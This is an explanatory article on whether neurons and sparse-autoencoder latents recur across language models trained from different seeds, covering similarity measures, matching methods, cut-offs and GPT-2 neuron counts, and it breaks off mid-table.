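# How Many Neurons and Features Recur Across Independently Trained Language Models

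## Neurons, features, seeds and the claim that they recur

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers choose the design and the training text, but its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, start out random. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts them until the predictions are good. Two training runs that differ only in their random start end with different weights and roughly the same skill. Whether they also end with the same working parts inside is a basic question in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. One way to answer it is to take the parts of one model, look for their counterparts in another, and report the share that has one. Researchers have done this for neurons, which are built into the model's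 design, and for latents, which are units that a second, smaller network extracts from the model's activity.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector for each one, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in very large ones. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. Each component computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explained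 in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. It has a vector of input weights w, a bias b and a vector of output weights u. Given the normalised residual stream x at some token, the neuron computes a single number, its activation:

a = σ(w · x + b)

The dot product w · x is large when x points in much the same direction as w. The function σ is nonlinear. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use heavily, it is the GeLU, σ(t) = t Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution; it stays near zero for clearly negative t and near t for clearly positive t. The neuron then adds a times u to the residual stream. Summing over all the neurons in the layer, plus a constant vector c, gives the whole block:

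MLP(x) = Σⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) uⱼ + c

A neuron's input weights determine which inputs activate it, and its output weights determine how its activation affects later computation. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The medium-sized GPT-2 model in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) has 98,304 neurons in total.

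One reason to try neurons first when comparing models is that rotating the neurons of an MLP would change its output, because σ acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, provided every weight matrix that touches it is rotated to match, so in theory the stream's individual coordinates mean nothing. In practice they are not quite arbitrary, an effect that *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes to Adam, a common training algorithm. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes like those of the MLP neurons a privileged basis and generally reserves the word "neuron" for them. Renumbering the neurons of a layer still changes nothing, so neuron 300 of one model has no special relation to neuron 300 of another, and anyone who wants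 its counterpart has to search for it.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as the text being medical or the previous token being a comma. It would be convenient if each neuron represented one feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes some neurons that do, and another that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers generated images to activate this neuron as strongly as possible, the images contained whiskers and furry legs, and also shiny car fronts, so it was not detecting a quality that cats and cars share. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. In large language models, neurons that cleanly represent a single feature seem to be rare.

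Features can recur across models even when neurons do not, which makes recurrence hard to count. Suppose two models both represent cats, cars and dogs, but one has a single neuron that responds to cats and cars, while the other has one that responds to cats and dogs. All three features recur, but the first model's cat-and-car neuron has no true counterpart in the second.

The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. A model can use these to represent more features, with some interference between them. Overlap causes little interference when features are rare, because they are seldom present together. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model with five features and two dimensions. When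 the features were always present, the model represented only the two most important ones. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

That demonstration used a toy model. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

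The word "feature" has no settled definition either. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the third and admit that it is slightly circular. The circularity is worse for a study of recurrence, because the definition makes recurrence part of what a feature is. It is safer to count units that one can locate in a file of weights, and to ask separately whether any of them captures a feature.

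### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that do not line up with neurons, the standard tool for finding those directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) give polysemanticity as the reason for comparing models through SAEs instead of neuron by neuron.

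The language model is already trained and stays fixed. Researchers run a large body of text through it and record the activation vector x at one chosen place, such as the residual stream after a given layer or the output of one MLP. The SAE then learns to rebuild those vectors from a few parts. In the baseline design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it goes like this:

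1. Encode. Subtract a learned offset p from x, multiply by an encoder matrix E and add a bias b. This gives one number per latent.
2. Keep few latents active. Set every negative number to zero, so that z = ReLU(E(x − p) + b), with a penalty in training that pushes most of z to zero.
3. Decode. Multiply z by a decoder matrix D and add the offset back, so that x̂ = Dz + p.
4. Compare. Measure the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², add the penalty, and adjust E, D, b and p to bring the total down. Repeat over millions or billions of tokens.

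Each latent therefore has an encoder direction (its row of E), a decoder direction (its column of D) and an activation (its entry in z). An SAE's latents together form its dictionary. Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that they capture features. A dictionary usually has far more latents than the vectors it reconstructs have dimensions. SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small open model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, often have 32,768 latents, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Even with that many latents, replacing GPT-4's real activations with the SAE's reconstructions worsened predictions to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

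SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep few latents active, which affects how many latents recur. The ReLU design adds an "L1 penalty" to the error, λ‖z‖₁, which is the sum of the activations times a constant. It penalises this sum rather than the number of active latents because that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty also shrinks every activation, including those that ought to be large. An SAE could lower the penalty without changing its output by making the activations tiny and the decoder directions very long, so researchers normally fix the decoder directions at length one.

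TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest activations for each token, setting the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents exactly, but a token that carries little information gets as many as one that carries a lot. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed this by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so the number can vary from token to token. One of the paper's SAEs used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection, so the result for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

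JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which the activation becomes zero and above which it passes through unchanged. Training penalises the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient to handle the jumps at the thresholds. Researchers can't set that number in advance, so they need repeated training runs to hit a target.

### The universality hypothesis

The best-known statement that internal parts recur comes from *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues made three claims they called speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits (small subnetworks that carry out a recognisable computation), and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The third claim is the universality hypothesis, which researchers had discussed earlier as "convergent learning".

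Their evidence came from vision models. Neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, appeared in several image classifiers with different architectures, including AlexNet and InceptionV1. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on a different set of images. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal, but they also saw a problem with the more systematic work that already existed, which is that two neurons can be highly correlated without detecting the same feature. A detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies, for example, would activate on many of the same images.

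"The same" also needs unpacking. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four senses in which something can be universal across models:

- Functional universality concerns behaviour: two networks, or two parts of them, give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- Algorithmic universality concerns the steps in between. Transformers trained to sort strings might all arrive at one sorting procedure, or at several.
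- Representational universality asks whether the internal states contain the same information, in whatever arrangement. Every network might represent a token's position in the text, for example.
- Implementation universality asks whether individual components take on the same specialised job, such as a neuron that activates on French text in each model.

Counts of recurring neurons and latents measure implementation universality. All four kinds of universality are matters of degree. Implementation universality can fail while the others hold. For example, two models may both represent position, one in a single neuron and the other across fifty.

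In practice, models can match in one sense but not in another. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a comparison of models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on judging which number is larger, found a consistent circuit within the Qwen family and qualitatively different ones in other families. Similar overall skill does not guarantee functional universality in the strict sense either. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small Pythia models of five sizes from ten random starts each. Average accuracy was generally consistent from run to run, but answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). So a low count of matching neurons would not by itself show that two models compute different things, and similar test scores are a poor guide to how many neurons will match.

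### What can differ between two runs

The model seed is the random starting point of the language model's own training. It often determines more than the initial weights. In the PolyPythias runs, it also determines the order of the training data. The training code shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences, so runs with different seeds train on the same corpus cut into different sequences.

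The SAE seed sets the autoencoder's random starting point, while the language model stays fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order. They changed only the initial weights, and the resulting dictionaries overlapped only in part.

Readers who confuse these two seeds can easily misread the numbers. Neurons are part of the model, so only the model seed affects them. A comparison of latents from two language models usually varies both seeds. If a latent has no counterpart, the other model may lack the feature, or the other autoencoder may have divided up the activations differently. The count alone does not distinguish these two cases.

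Researchers can also change the training text, the size of the model, or the model family, meaning the developer's combination of design, tokenizer and training. Changing the family tends to change several of the other factors too. It can also interfere with the measurement. Lan and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer, because their pairing method requires both models to process identical tokens.

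Changing the model seed is the smallest of the changes to the language model. Both runs have the same number of layers and neurons, the same tokenizer, and the same regularities to learn from the text, so only the random start can lead them to different neurons or features. Gurnee and colleagues chose this comparison because it offers the "most favorable experimental conditions" for finding universality, and they hoped it would give a rough bound on how much recurs under larger changes. In their models, 1–5% of neurons passed the test. The bound assumes that larger changes reduce the overlap, which makes most sense when size is held constant. If more features really do get dedicated neurons in larger networks, two large models from different families could share more than two small models that differ only in seed.

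Nobody has settled that by experiment, partly because training the same model many times is expensive. Gurnee and colleagues used ten GPT-2 runs at two sizes. The larger size has 355 million parameters and the largest PolyPythias models have 410 million, both tiny by current standards.

### Why the share matters

Explaining one neuron or circuit properly can take a researcher weeks. If it recurs, the explanation has a good chance of holding in the next model too, and Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could consult for any network. If it does not recur, researchers have to start again with each new model. Olah and colleagues compared this to studying cells in a world where every species had its own organelles, and thought that researchers would then have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models. Gurnee and colleagues argue that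 the less the details recur, the less sense it makes to study them by hand, and the stronger the case for automated methods. They add that the parts that do recur are probably more fundamental and deserve attention first.

Recurrence could also help researchers choose among the many ways to break a set of activation vectors into parts, since accurate reconstruction does not single one out. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, but its dictionary would have no structure worth studying. Some researchers hope to list all the features in a model and then check safety properties against the list. Paulo and Belrose observe that this seems to presuppose that one correct decomposition exists and that SAEs can find it. If both are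 true, independent runs should find the same decomposition, so disagreement would count against these assumptions. Agreement would be weaker evidence for them, because runs that share their training text and method might agree for that reason alone.

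## How two units are judged to be the same

To count the units that recur, researchers need a similarity measure, a way of choosing which units to pair, and a cut-off above which a pair counts as a match. These choices can change the count by more than a factor of ten. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compared five small SAEs trained on the same language model. With the same pairing method and cut-off, about 1% of latents had a match by one similarity measure and about 30% by another.

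### Directions, activations and effects

Latents j and k come from different SAEs trained at the same place in the same model. Latent j has a unit-length decoder direction dⱼ and a nonnegative activation zⱼ that varies from token to token. It contributes zⱼdⱼ to the reconstruction of the activation vector x.

The quickest comparison uses only the directions:

decoder similarity = dⱼ · dₖ

Cosine similarity compares two units by the angle between their weight vectors. It can be computed from the two models' weights without any text, but the vectors must lie in a common space. Two separately trained language models don't have one, because their internal coordinates need not line up.

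The next measure uses only the activations. Writing E for the average over the tokens of some text:

activation similarity = E[zⱼzₖ] / √(E[zⱼ²] E[zₖ²])

The cosine similarity between two latents' activations equals 1 when the activations are proportional on every token, and 0 when the latents are never active together. It can compare latents or neurons across models, although studies of neurons usually use the Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each unit's mean.

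The third measure concerns what a latent does to the model's output. Let F be the part of the model after the SAE's location. Removing latent j's contribution changes the output by eⱼ = F(x − zⱼdⱼ) − F(x), and the comparison is again a kind of cosine:

causal similarity = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²)

Suvorikova and colleagues proved that these measures can disagree even when both SAEs reconstruct activations perfectly. For example, if every activation vector lies along one direction g, so that x = tg for some positive number t, an SAE can rebuild x exactly with two latents that both have direction g, one active when t is at most 2 and the other when t is above 2. The "low" latent of one such SAE and the "high" latent of an identical SAE have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. The opposite can happen when x = t(g₁ + g₂), with g₁ and g₂ perpendicular. Two latents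 with the same activation t, one pointing along g₁ and the other along g₂, also rebuild x exactly, but their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

When F is linear, causal similarity equals activation similarity times the cosine between the two decoder directions after F has transformed them. It therefore cannot exceed activation similarity, so latents that are never active together cannot have similar effects by this measure. Decoder similarity sets no such limit. Two directions with a cosine of 0.98 can have opposite effects if the later layers discard the large component they share and keep only the small one in which they differ. Real models are not linear, so for them the result is an approximation that works best when the latents' contributions are small.

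Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how often matched latents do the same thing in image models, rather than language models. Li removed a latent from one SAE and, separately, its closest counterpart by decoder direction from an SAE with another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes in output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Across three settings, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or when the second SAE had random decoder directions.

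At the layer where the removal takes place, the same error has a simple formula:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder similarity, ρ is the activation similarity, and r is the ratio of the second latent's overall activation size to the first's. The lowest error that any r can give is 1 − c²ρ², so a pair can meet Li's limit of 0.25 only if c times ρ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder similarity of 0.7, the usual cut-off in studies of recurrence, has an error of at least 0.51 even if its activations match perfectly. In Li's tests the layer-level error predicted the output well, and on the first set of test images it was wrong for at most 1.3% of the matched pairs in any setting. A latent that counts as recurring at 0.7 may therefore be similar to the original but still a poor replacement for it.

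### One counterpart or several

The simplest way to pair latents is to match each one in the first SAE with the most similar latent in the second. This nearest-neighbour method takes little compute and gives each latent its own score. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 96 SAEs. But several latents can get the same match, and swapping the two SAEs can change the result.

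The main alternative is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Every latent gets a partner, including those with no real counterpart, so a pairing alone isn't evidence of recurrence. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, turned this pairing into a single score for two dictionaries of n latents each:

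PW-MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cosine| over n one-to-one pairs

The name stands for "pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient", although the score compares decoder directions, not activations. It equals 1 if the dictionaries are identical apart from the order, length and sign of their directions. Ignoring the sign is lenient because two latents that point in opposite directions count as a match, even though they have opposite effects if their activations are never negative. The score is slow to compute for large dictionaries. A pair with 65,536 latents each took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

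Song and colleagues want SAE developers to report this score alongside reconstruction error and sparsity, because SAEs that reconstruct equally well can differ a lot in consistency. They also argue that instability is not inevitable, and they support this theoretically for TopK SAEs. Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct the same data perfectly with at most k active latents at a time, and in each dictionary different sets of k activations always produce different outputs. If the data are varied enough, the dictionaries must be the same except for the order and scale of their latents.

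The requirement that the examples be "varied enough" is demanding. The theorem relies on a special set of k(n choose k)² examples, which is 940,800 for just 16 latents with three active. Song and colleagues' synthetic test with as many total and active latents used only 50,000 examples, yet TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97. The condition is evidently stricter than necessary in easy cases. Nobody can check it for a language model, because the true features are unknown.

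On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. PW-MCC is an average similarity, so it measures something different from the partial overlap that Paulo and Belrose reported, and it can be high even when many matches are poor. In one pair of Song and colleagues' SAEs, 2,743 of the 16,383 matched pairs had a cosine below 0.58. They had also tuned each type of SAE for the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical result. Latents with higher cosine similarity did tend to have more similar explanations. When a language model explained the matched latents and rated the similarity of the explanations from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.12 averaged 1.7.

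SAEs can also score low against each other even when they recover the true features. In another synthetic test, SAEs with 160 latents were trained on data with 80 true features. Their directions matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. Several latents could fit the same true feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

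The pairing method usually matters little when latents are compared by decoder direction. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbour. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest neighbours with one-to-one pairs and got almost the same set of matched latents, with an intersection over union of 0.978. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a study of the image model CLIP, the ranking of methods by consistency stayed the same whether the pairing used directions or activation patterns.

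*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) notes that pairing by direction can still match latents that are active at unrelated times in a patient's record. To avoid this, the paper takes all candidates with a cosine above 0.7 and chooses the one whose activation over time correlates best with that of the latent being matched. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter safeguard. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on decoder directions and once on encoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a version of this strict count along with two looser measures, the average best cosine and the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7.

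The similarity measure can matter far more. The scores below are averages over ten pairs of SAEs from Suvorikova and colleagues' experiment on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories. Only the scoring rule and the test stories differ between scores.

| Scoring rule | Animal stories | Family stories |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder similarity, one-to-one, mean | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Decoder similarity, nearest neighbour, mean | 0.44 | 0.44 |
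| Decoder similarity, share at 0.7 or above | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Activation similarity, one-to-one, mean | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Activation similarity, nearest neighbour, mean | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Activation similarity, share at 0.7 or above | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Pearson correlation, one-to-one, mean | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Switching between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour pairing changes the averages by 0.03 to 0.06. Comparing activations instead of directions multiplies the share above the cut-off by more than 25.

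### Cut-offs and chance

Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and 49% of each one's squared length lies along the other's direction. Paulo and Belrose chose 0.7 as the cut-off because the similarities in their data formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor ones, and 0.7 fell between them. The value has no theoretical basis, and in data without such a gap, small changes to the cut-off can reclassify many latents.

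Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cut-off for several types of SAE. Raising it lowered the share of stable latents (those that reappear in at least 95% of retrained SAEs) for every type, but did not change how the types ranked. Comparisons made under the same rule are therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves, which mean little unless the cut-off is reported.

A score should also be compared with the value expected by chance, which depends on how the score is computed. In a space with 768 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so a random pair will practically never reach 0.7. A nearest-neighbour score has a higher chance value because it takes the best of many pairs. With 32,768 random directions to choose from, the best cosine is about 0.15 on average. TinyStories-1M has only 64 dimensions, and each SAE in the table has 64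 latents, so the chance value is near 0.3. The observed average of 0.44 is about 0.14 above that.

Activation similarity has a different baseline. If two latents are each active on a share p of tokens, always at the same strength and independently of each other, their similarity is p. This is negligible for latents active on one token in a thousand, but the TinyStories-1M SAEs keep 16 of their 64 latents active on every token, so p averages 0.25. Choosing the best of 64 candidates raises the score further. This probably explains part of the gap between 1% and 30%. Using Pearson correlation instead removes the contribution of the means and lowers the one-to-one average from 0.57 to 0.48. Gurnee and colleagues' excess correlation for GPT-2 neurons already includes such a baseline.

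Reconstruction error cannot replace these checks. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes SAEs trained with limited computing power. Their reconstruction seemed to have converged, but the similarity between their decoders was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. Longer training increased the agreement between decoders, but agreement between activations lagged behind.

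Random directions are still an easy baseline to beat, because activation vectors are not spread evenly through space and any two SAEs might pick up the same unevenness. Gerasimov and colleagues set a harder baseline by training SAEs on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random, with the same architecture and settings. The share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of cut-offs, while SAEs trained on the real GPT-2 kept a large stable group. The matches between SAEs trained on the real GPT-2 therefore depend on something it learned in training, and not only on its architecture or the SAE method.

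### Splitting and absorption

A feature often doesn't have exactly one latent in each dictionary, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. In feature splitting, one latent in one SAE corresponds to several narrower latents in another. For example, a latent for dates might correspond to separate latents for days, months and years.

Suvorikova and colleagues analysed an idealised split in which the first SAE has a parent latent with activation z and direction d, and the second has n child latents with the same direction. Whenever the parent is active, exactly one child is active, at the same strength, so the children together reproduce the parent's contribution perfectly. A latent's activation energy is the average of its squared activation. If a child accounts for a share f of the parent's energy, then E[z × child] = f E[z²], and its activation similarity to the parent is f/√f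 = √f. With an even split, f is 1/n and the similarity is 1/√n. The last column of this table gives the error from removing one child in place of the parent, which is 1 − f by Li's formula.

| Children | Decoder similarity | Activation similarity | Removal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With activation similarity and a cut-off of 0.7, the parent has a match if it has two children but not if it has three, even though the second SAE represents the feature completely in both cases. With decoder similarity, every child counts as a perfect match however many there are, although removing one would leave at least half of the parent's contribution in place. A child would need at least 75% of the parent's energy to meet Li's limit.

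The pairing method also affects how a split latent is counted. When a parent latent in one SAE corresponds to two child latents in another, a nearest-neighbour search from either SAE finds a match for every latent, so the split counts as full agreement. A one-to-one pairing matches the parent to only one child and leaves the other to pair with an unrelated latent, so the same split counts as a missing latent.

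Feature absorption happens when a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. Suppose the first SAE has a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", and both are active on "lion". In the second SAE, the L latent is inactive on "lion", and the lion latent also represents the starting letter, so its decoder direction is a mixture of the two original directions.

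In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of this case, the original L and lion directions are perpendicular, and the L latent's activation on "lion" is c times the lion latent's. The two lion latents are active on exactly the same tokens, so their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder similarity is 1/√(1 + c²), which is 0.71 when c is 1 and 0.45 when c is 2. The two L latents have identical directions, but if a share φ of the original L latent's energy falls on "lion", their activation similarity is √(1 − φ), or 0.89 for a share of 20%.

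A split lowers the activation similarity without changing the directions, whereas absorption can change the specific latent's direction without changing when it is active. Using both measures helps distinguish these cases from a feature that is missing altogether. Requiring a pair to reach 0.7 on both would make them harder to distinguish, because the parent in a three-way split and the lion latent when c is 2 would fail just as a missing feature does.

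### Weighing latents by energy

Optimal transport is a mathematical method for moving mass from one distribution to another at the lowest total cost, and it allows one latent to have several partial counterparts. Suvorikova and colleagues set each latent's mass to its share of its dictionary's total activation energy, aⱼ in the first SAE and bₖ in the second. A transport plan is a table P whose entry Pⱼₖ is the amount of mass that goes from latent j to latent k. Each row must add up to aⱼ and each column to bₖ. The method chooses the plan with the lowest value of

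Σ Pⱼₖ × 2(1 − activation similarity of j and k) + ε × spreading term

The spreading term is smallest when each latent's mass goes to all the latents of the other SAE in proportion to their own mass, so a larger ε produces a more diffuse plan.

When a parent is split evenly among three children and no other units are considered, the plan sends a third of the parent's mass to each child, which correctly totals 100% for the group. Applying a 0.7 cut-off to individual pairs would bring the old problem back, because each pair has a similarity of only 0.58 and none of the mass would count.

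The plan can also describe lopsided relationships, which a yes-or-no match would hide. Two of the TinyStories-1M SAEs each had a latent that responded mainly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 99% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's mass.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the result depends on ε, and no value of ε is clearly correct. When an SAE is compared with itself, each latent's mass should return to that latent. At the ε that Suvorikova and colleagues used for their larger models, 73–81% of the mass did so for GPT-2 small and TinyStories-33M, but only 28–29% for Pythia-160M. So for Pythia, most of the apparent spreading across counterparts would occur even between identical dictionaries.

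According to Gerasimov and colleagues, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, an anonymous paper under review in 2026, compares cosine and optimal-transport matching by ablating the matched latents or substituting one for another. Such tests would help show whether the extra flexibility of optimal transport finds better counterparts or only more diffuse ones.

Weighting latents by energy can change the measured recurrence rate even when the matches are the same. In a hypothetical SAE with 3,072 latents, ten latents hold half the energy. All ten recur, along with 30% of the other latents, and that 30% holds 30% of the remaining energy. The recurrence rate is then about 30% by count and 65% by energy.

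In GPT-2 small, Suvorikova and colleagues found that 6 to 11 latents held about half of the activation energy, in SAEs with 3,072 or 6,144 latents. In TinyStories-33M, two or three latents held about half. These latents were active in most documents, often on punctuation and function words such as "the". An energy-weighted score therefore depends heavily on a few very common latents, while a plain count depends mostly on the thousands of weaker ones.

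SAEs disagree most on the weaker latents. Across the three larger models, the latents that held the top half of the energy accounted for 16–29% of the transport cost, while those that held the bottom tenth accounted for 28–40%. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern with decoder directions and activation frequency. The average cosine between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. The plain count is more useful to a researcher who wants a complete list of a model's features, since a rare feature may matter as much as a common one. Energy weighting is better for measuring how much of the model's activity two dictionaries describe in the same way.

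Energy and activation similarity also depend on the comparison text. In TinyStories-1M, the same SAEs agreed less on family stories than on animal stories. The difference was 15 standard errors with energy weights, but only 1.5 with equal weights, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Three larger models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, showed no reliable difference between the two topics with ten SAE seeds each.

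## The share of GPT-2 neurons that recurs across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues made the best-known count of recurring neurons, using ten models that researchers at Stanford had trained and released. Five are copies of GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons (36,864 in total), and five are copies of GPT-2-medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 (98,304 in total). Within each size, the copies, labelled a to e, differ only in their seed. Gurnee and colleagues took copy a as the reference and looked for a counterpart to each of its neurons in b, c, d and e.

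### Excess correlation

They ran 100 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, through every model in sequences of 512 tokens. They ignored padding, newlines and the marker that opens each sequence. The GPT-2 models were trained on OpenWebText, so the comparison text differed somewhat from their training data.

For neuron i of model a and neuron j of another model m, the Pearson correlation is

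ρ(i, j) = E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢ σⱼ)

where v is the activation, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation over all the tokens. The search for a counterpart covers every neuron in every layer of the other model, which for GPT-2-medium means 9.7 billion correlations per pair of models. Storing the activations first would take tens of terabytes (the paper's figure of 36 petabytes looks like a slip), so Gurnee and colleagues kept running totals instead: the mean and the sum of squares for each neuron, and the sum of products for each pair. These are enough to work out every correlation at the end.

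Like any nearest-neighbour score, the best of 98,304 correlations needs a chance value to compare it with. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after scrambling the other model. They multiplied the activations of each layer by a matrix of random numbers, which replaces the layer's neurons with an equal number of artificial units, each a random weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. This is roughly a random rotation of the layer's activation space. Together the artificial units carry the same information as the neurons did, but no unit lines up with a single neuron. Writing ρ̄ for correlations with these units, the excess correlation of neuron i is

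excess(i) = average over m of [ maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ̄(i, j) ]

and the neuron counts as universal if the result is above 0.5.

Here is one neuron with invented numbers:

| | Model b | Model c | Model d | Model e | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best correlation with a real neuron | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.815 |
| Best correlation with a random mixture | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.245 |
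| Difference | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

At 0.57, this neuron is universal.

The rotated baseline tests whether the layer has a privileged basis, that is, whether the neurons' own axes matter. If training determined what a layer represents as a whole but distributed it over the neurons arbitrarily, the real neurons of model b would resemble neuron i no more closely than random mixtures of them do, and the excess would be close to zero. A large excess means that a single neuron in each model represents much the same thing.

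The measure favours neurons that are distinctive within their layer as well as reproducible, because distinctive neurons have a lower baseline. If the 4,096 neurons of a layer were independent and equally variable, a neuron with a perfect match in that layer would have a correlation of only about 0.06 with the best of the layer's random mixtures, because the match is just one of the 4,096 neurons in each mixture. Nearly all of its raw correlation would count as excess. A neuron whose activity follows a pattern common to much of the layer has a higher baseline. With a best correlation of 0.90 and a baseline of 0.45, it would fail even though the other model contains a very close match.

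### The counts

In GPT-2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed. In GPT-2-small, 4.16% passed (about 1,530 neurons), and in Pythia-160M, 1.26% (about 460). Other researchers usually quote these shares as "1–5%". Gurnee and colleagues report the GPT-2-medium share as 1.23%, but their counts give 1.27%, a difference of about 44 neurons that doesn't affect the argument. The mismatch is also in the version they published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2024.

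Because the score is an average over four models, a neuron could pass without having a counterpart in all of them. For example, excesses of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0 average 0.525, which is enough to pass. This seems to be uncommon, because a neuron with a good match in one model usually has a fairly good one in the others. For each neuron, Gurnee and colleagues found the best correlation in each of the four models and subtracted the lowest of these from the highest. The difference averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones.

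A neuron in model a also usually has its closest match at a similar depth in the other models. This isn't built into the search, which could pair a neuron in layer 2 with one in layer 20. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that studies of larger models could reduce computation by comparing only neighbouring layers.

### How firm the figure is

Gurnee and colleagues write that no principled threshold exists, and the choice of 0.5 matters a great deal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the test on the five GPT-2-small models at three points in training, with 5 million tokens. They also moved the threshold:

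| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
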